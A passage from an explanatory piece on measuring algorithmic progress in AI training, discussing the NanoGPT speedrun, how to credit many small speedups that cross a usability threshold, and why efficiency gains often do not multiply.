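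A plateau is hard to prove permanent, because a method that has stopped improving might start improving again later. The original Transformer on Path-X is a likely example of a permanent plateau, because nobody has found an amount of ordinary training that matches the effect of self-pretraining. In such a case, researchers can say only that the gain is at least as large as anyone has tested.

### Many small gains and one threshold

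A speedup that crosses a feasibility threshold is often the product of many smaller ones. An unusually well-documented example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than 90 seconds across 82 records. In July 2026, METR reported that by some measures training had become 700 times as efficient since GPT-2.

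A 700-fold gain equals about 650 successive savings of 1%. The real savings were uneven, especially early on, when contributors could copy techniques that other researchers had developed. From the nineteenth record onwards, training time fell by 57% in many steps, none larger than 8%. METR interviewed two contributors, had a language model estimate the work behind each record, and concluded that a 1% saving now takes very roughly 16 hours of labour. That estimate leaves out much of the earlier research that the contributors built on.

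Suppose a researcher can use this training program only if it finishes within two minutes. It initially takes three minutes, and each of 41 contributors in turn cuts its running time by 1%. After 40 contributions it takes 120.4 seconds, which is too slow, and after the 41st it takes 119.2. The last contributor appears to have made the program usable, but did no more than any of the other 40.

One way to assign credit is to ask whether the program would have met the limit without a given step. After 41 steps, the program would miss the limit if any one of them were removed, so each contributor could claim to have made the difference. A 42nd step reduces the time to 118 seconds. The program would then meet the limit even if any single step were removed, so no contributor could claim credit under this test.

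Dividing the credit on a logarithmic scale is fairer. The program had to become 1.5 times as fast. A saving of 1% gets about 2.5% of the credit and a saving of 8% gets about 21%, regardless of which came first, so the step that crosses the threshold gets no extra credit. This also explains why someone who looks only for large improvements may find no cause for a sudden change in what people can do.

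This works only if the savings multiply, and often they don't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested four changes that developers made to the Transformer after 2017. Removing them one at a time suggested that together they should make training about 3.5 times as efficient. When the researchers removed all four at once, efficiency differed by only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. An old component can do badly among new ones because they don't fit together, which makes its replacement look more important than it was.
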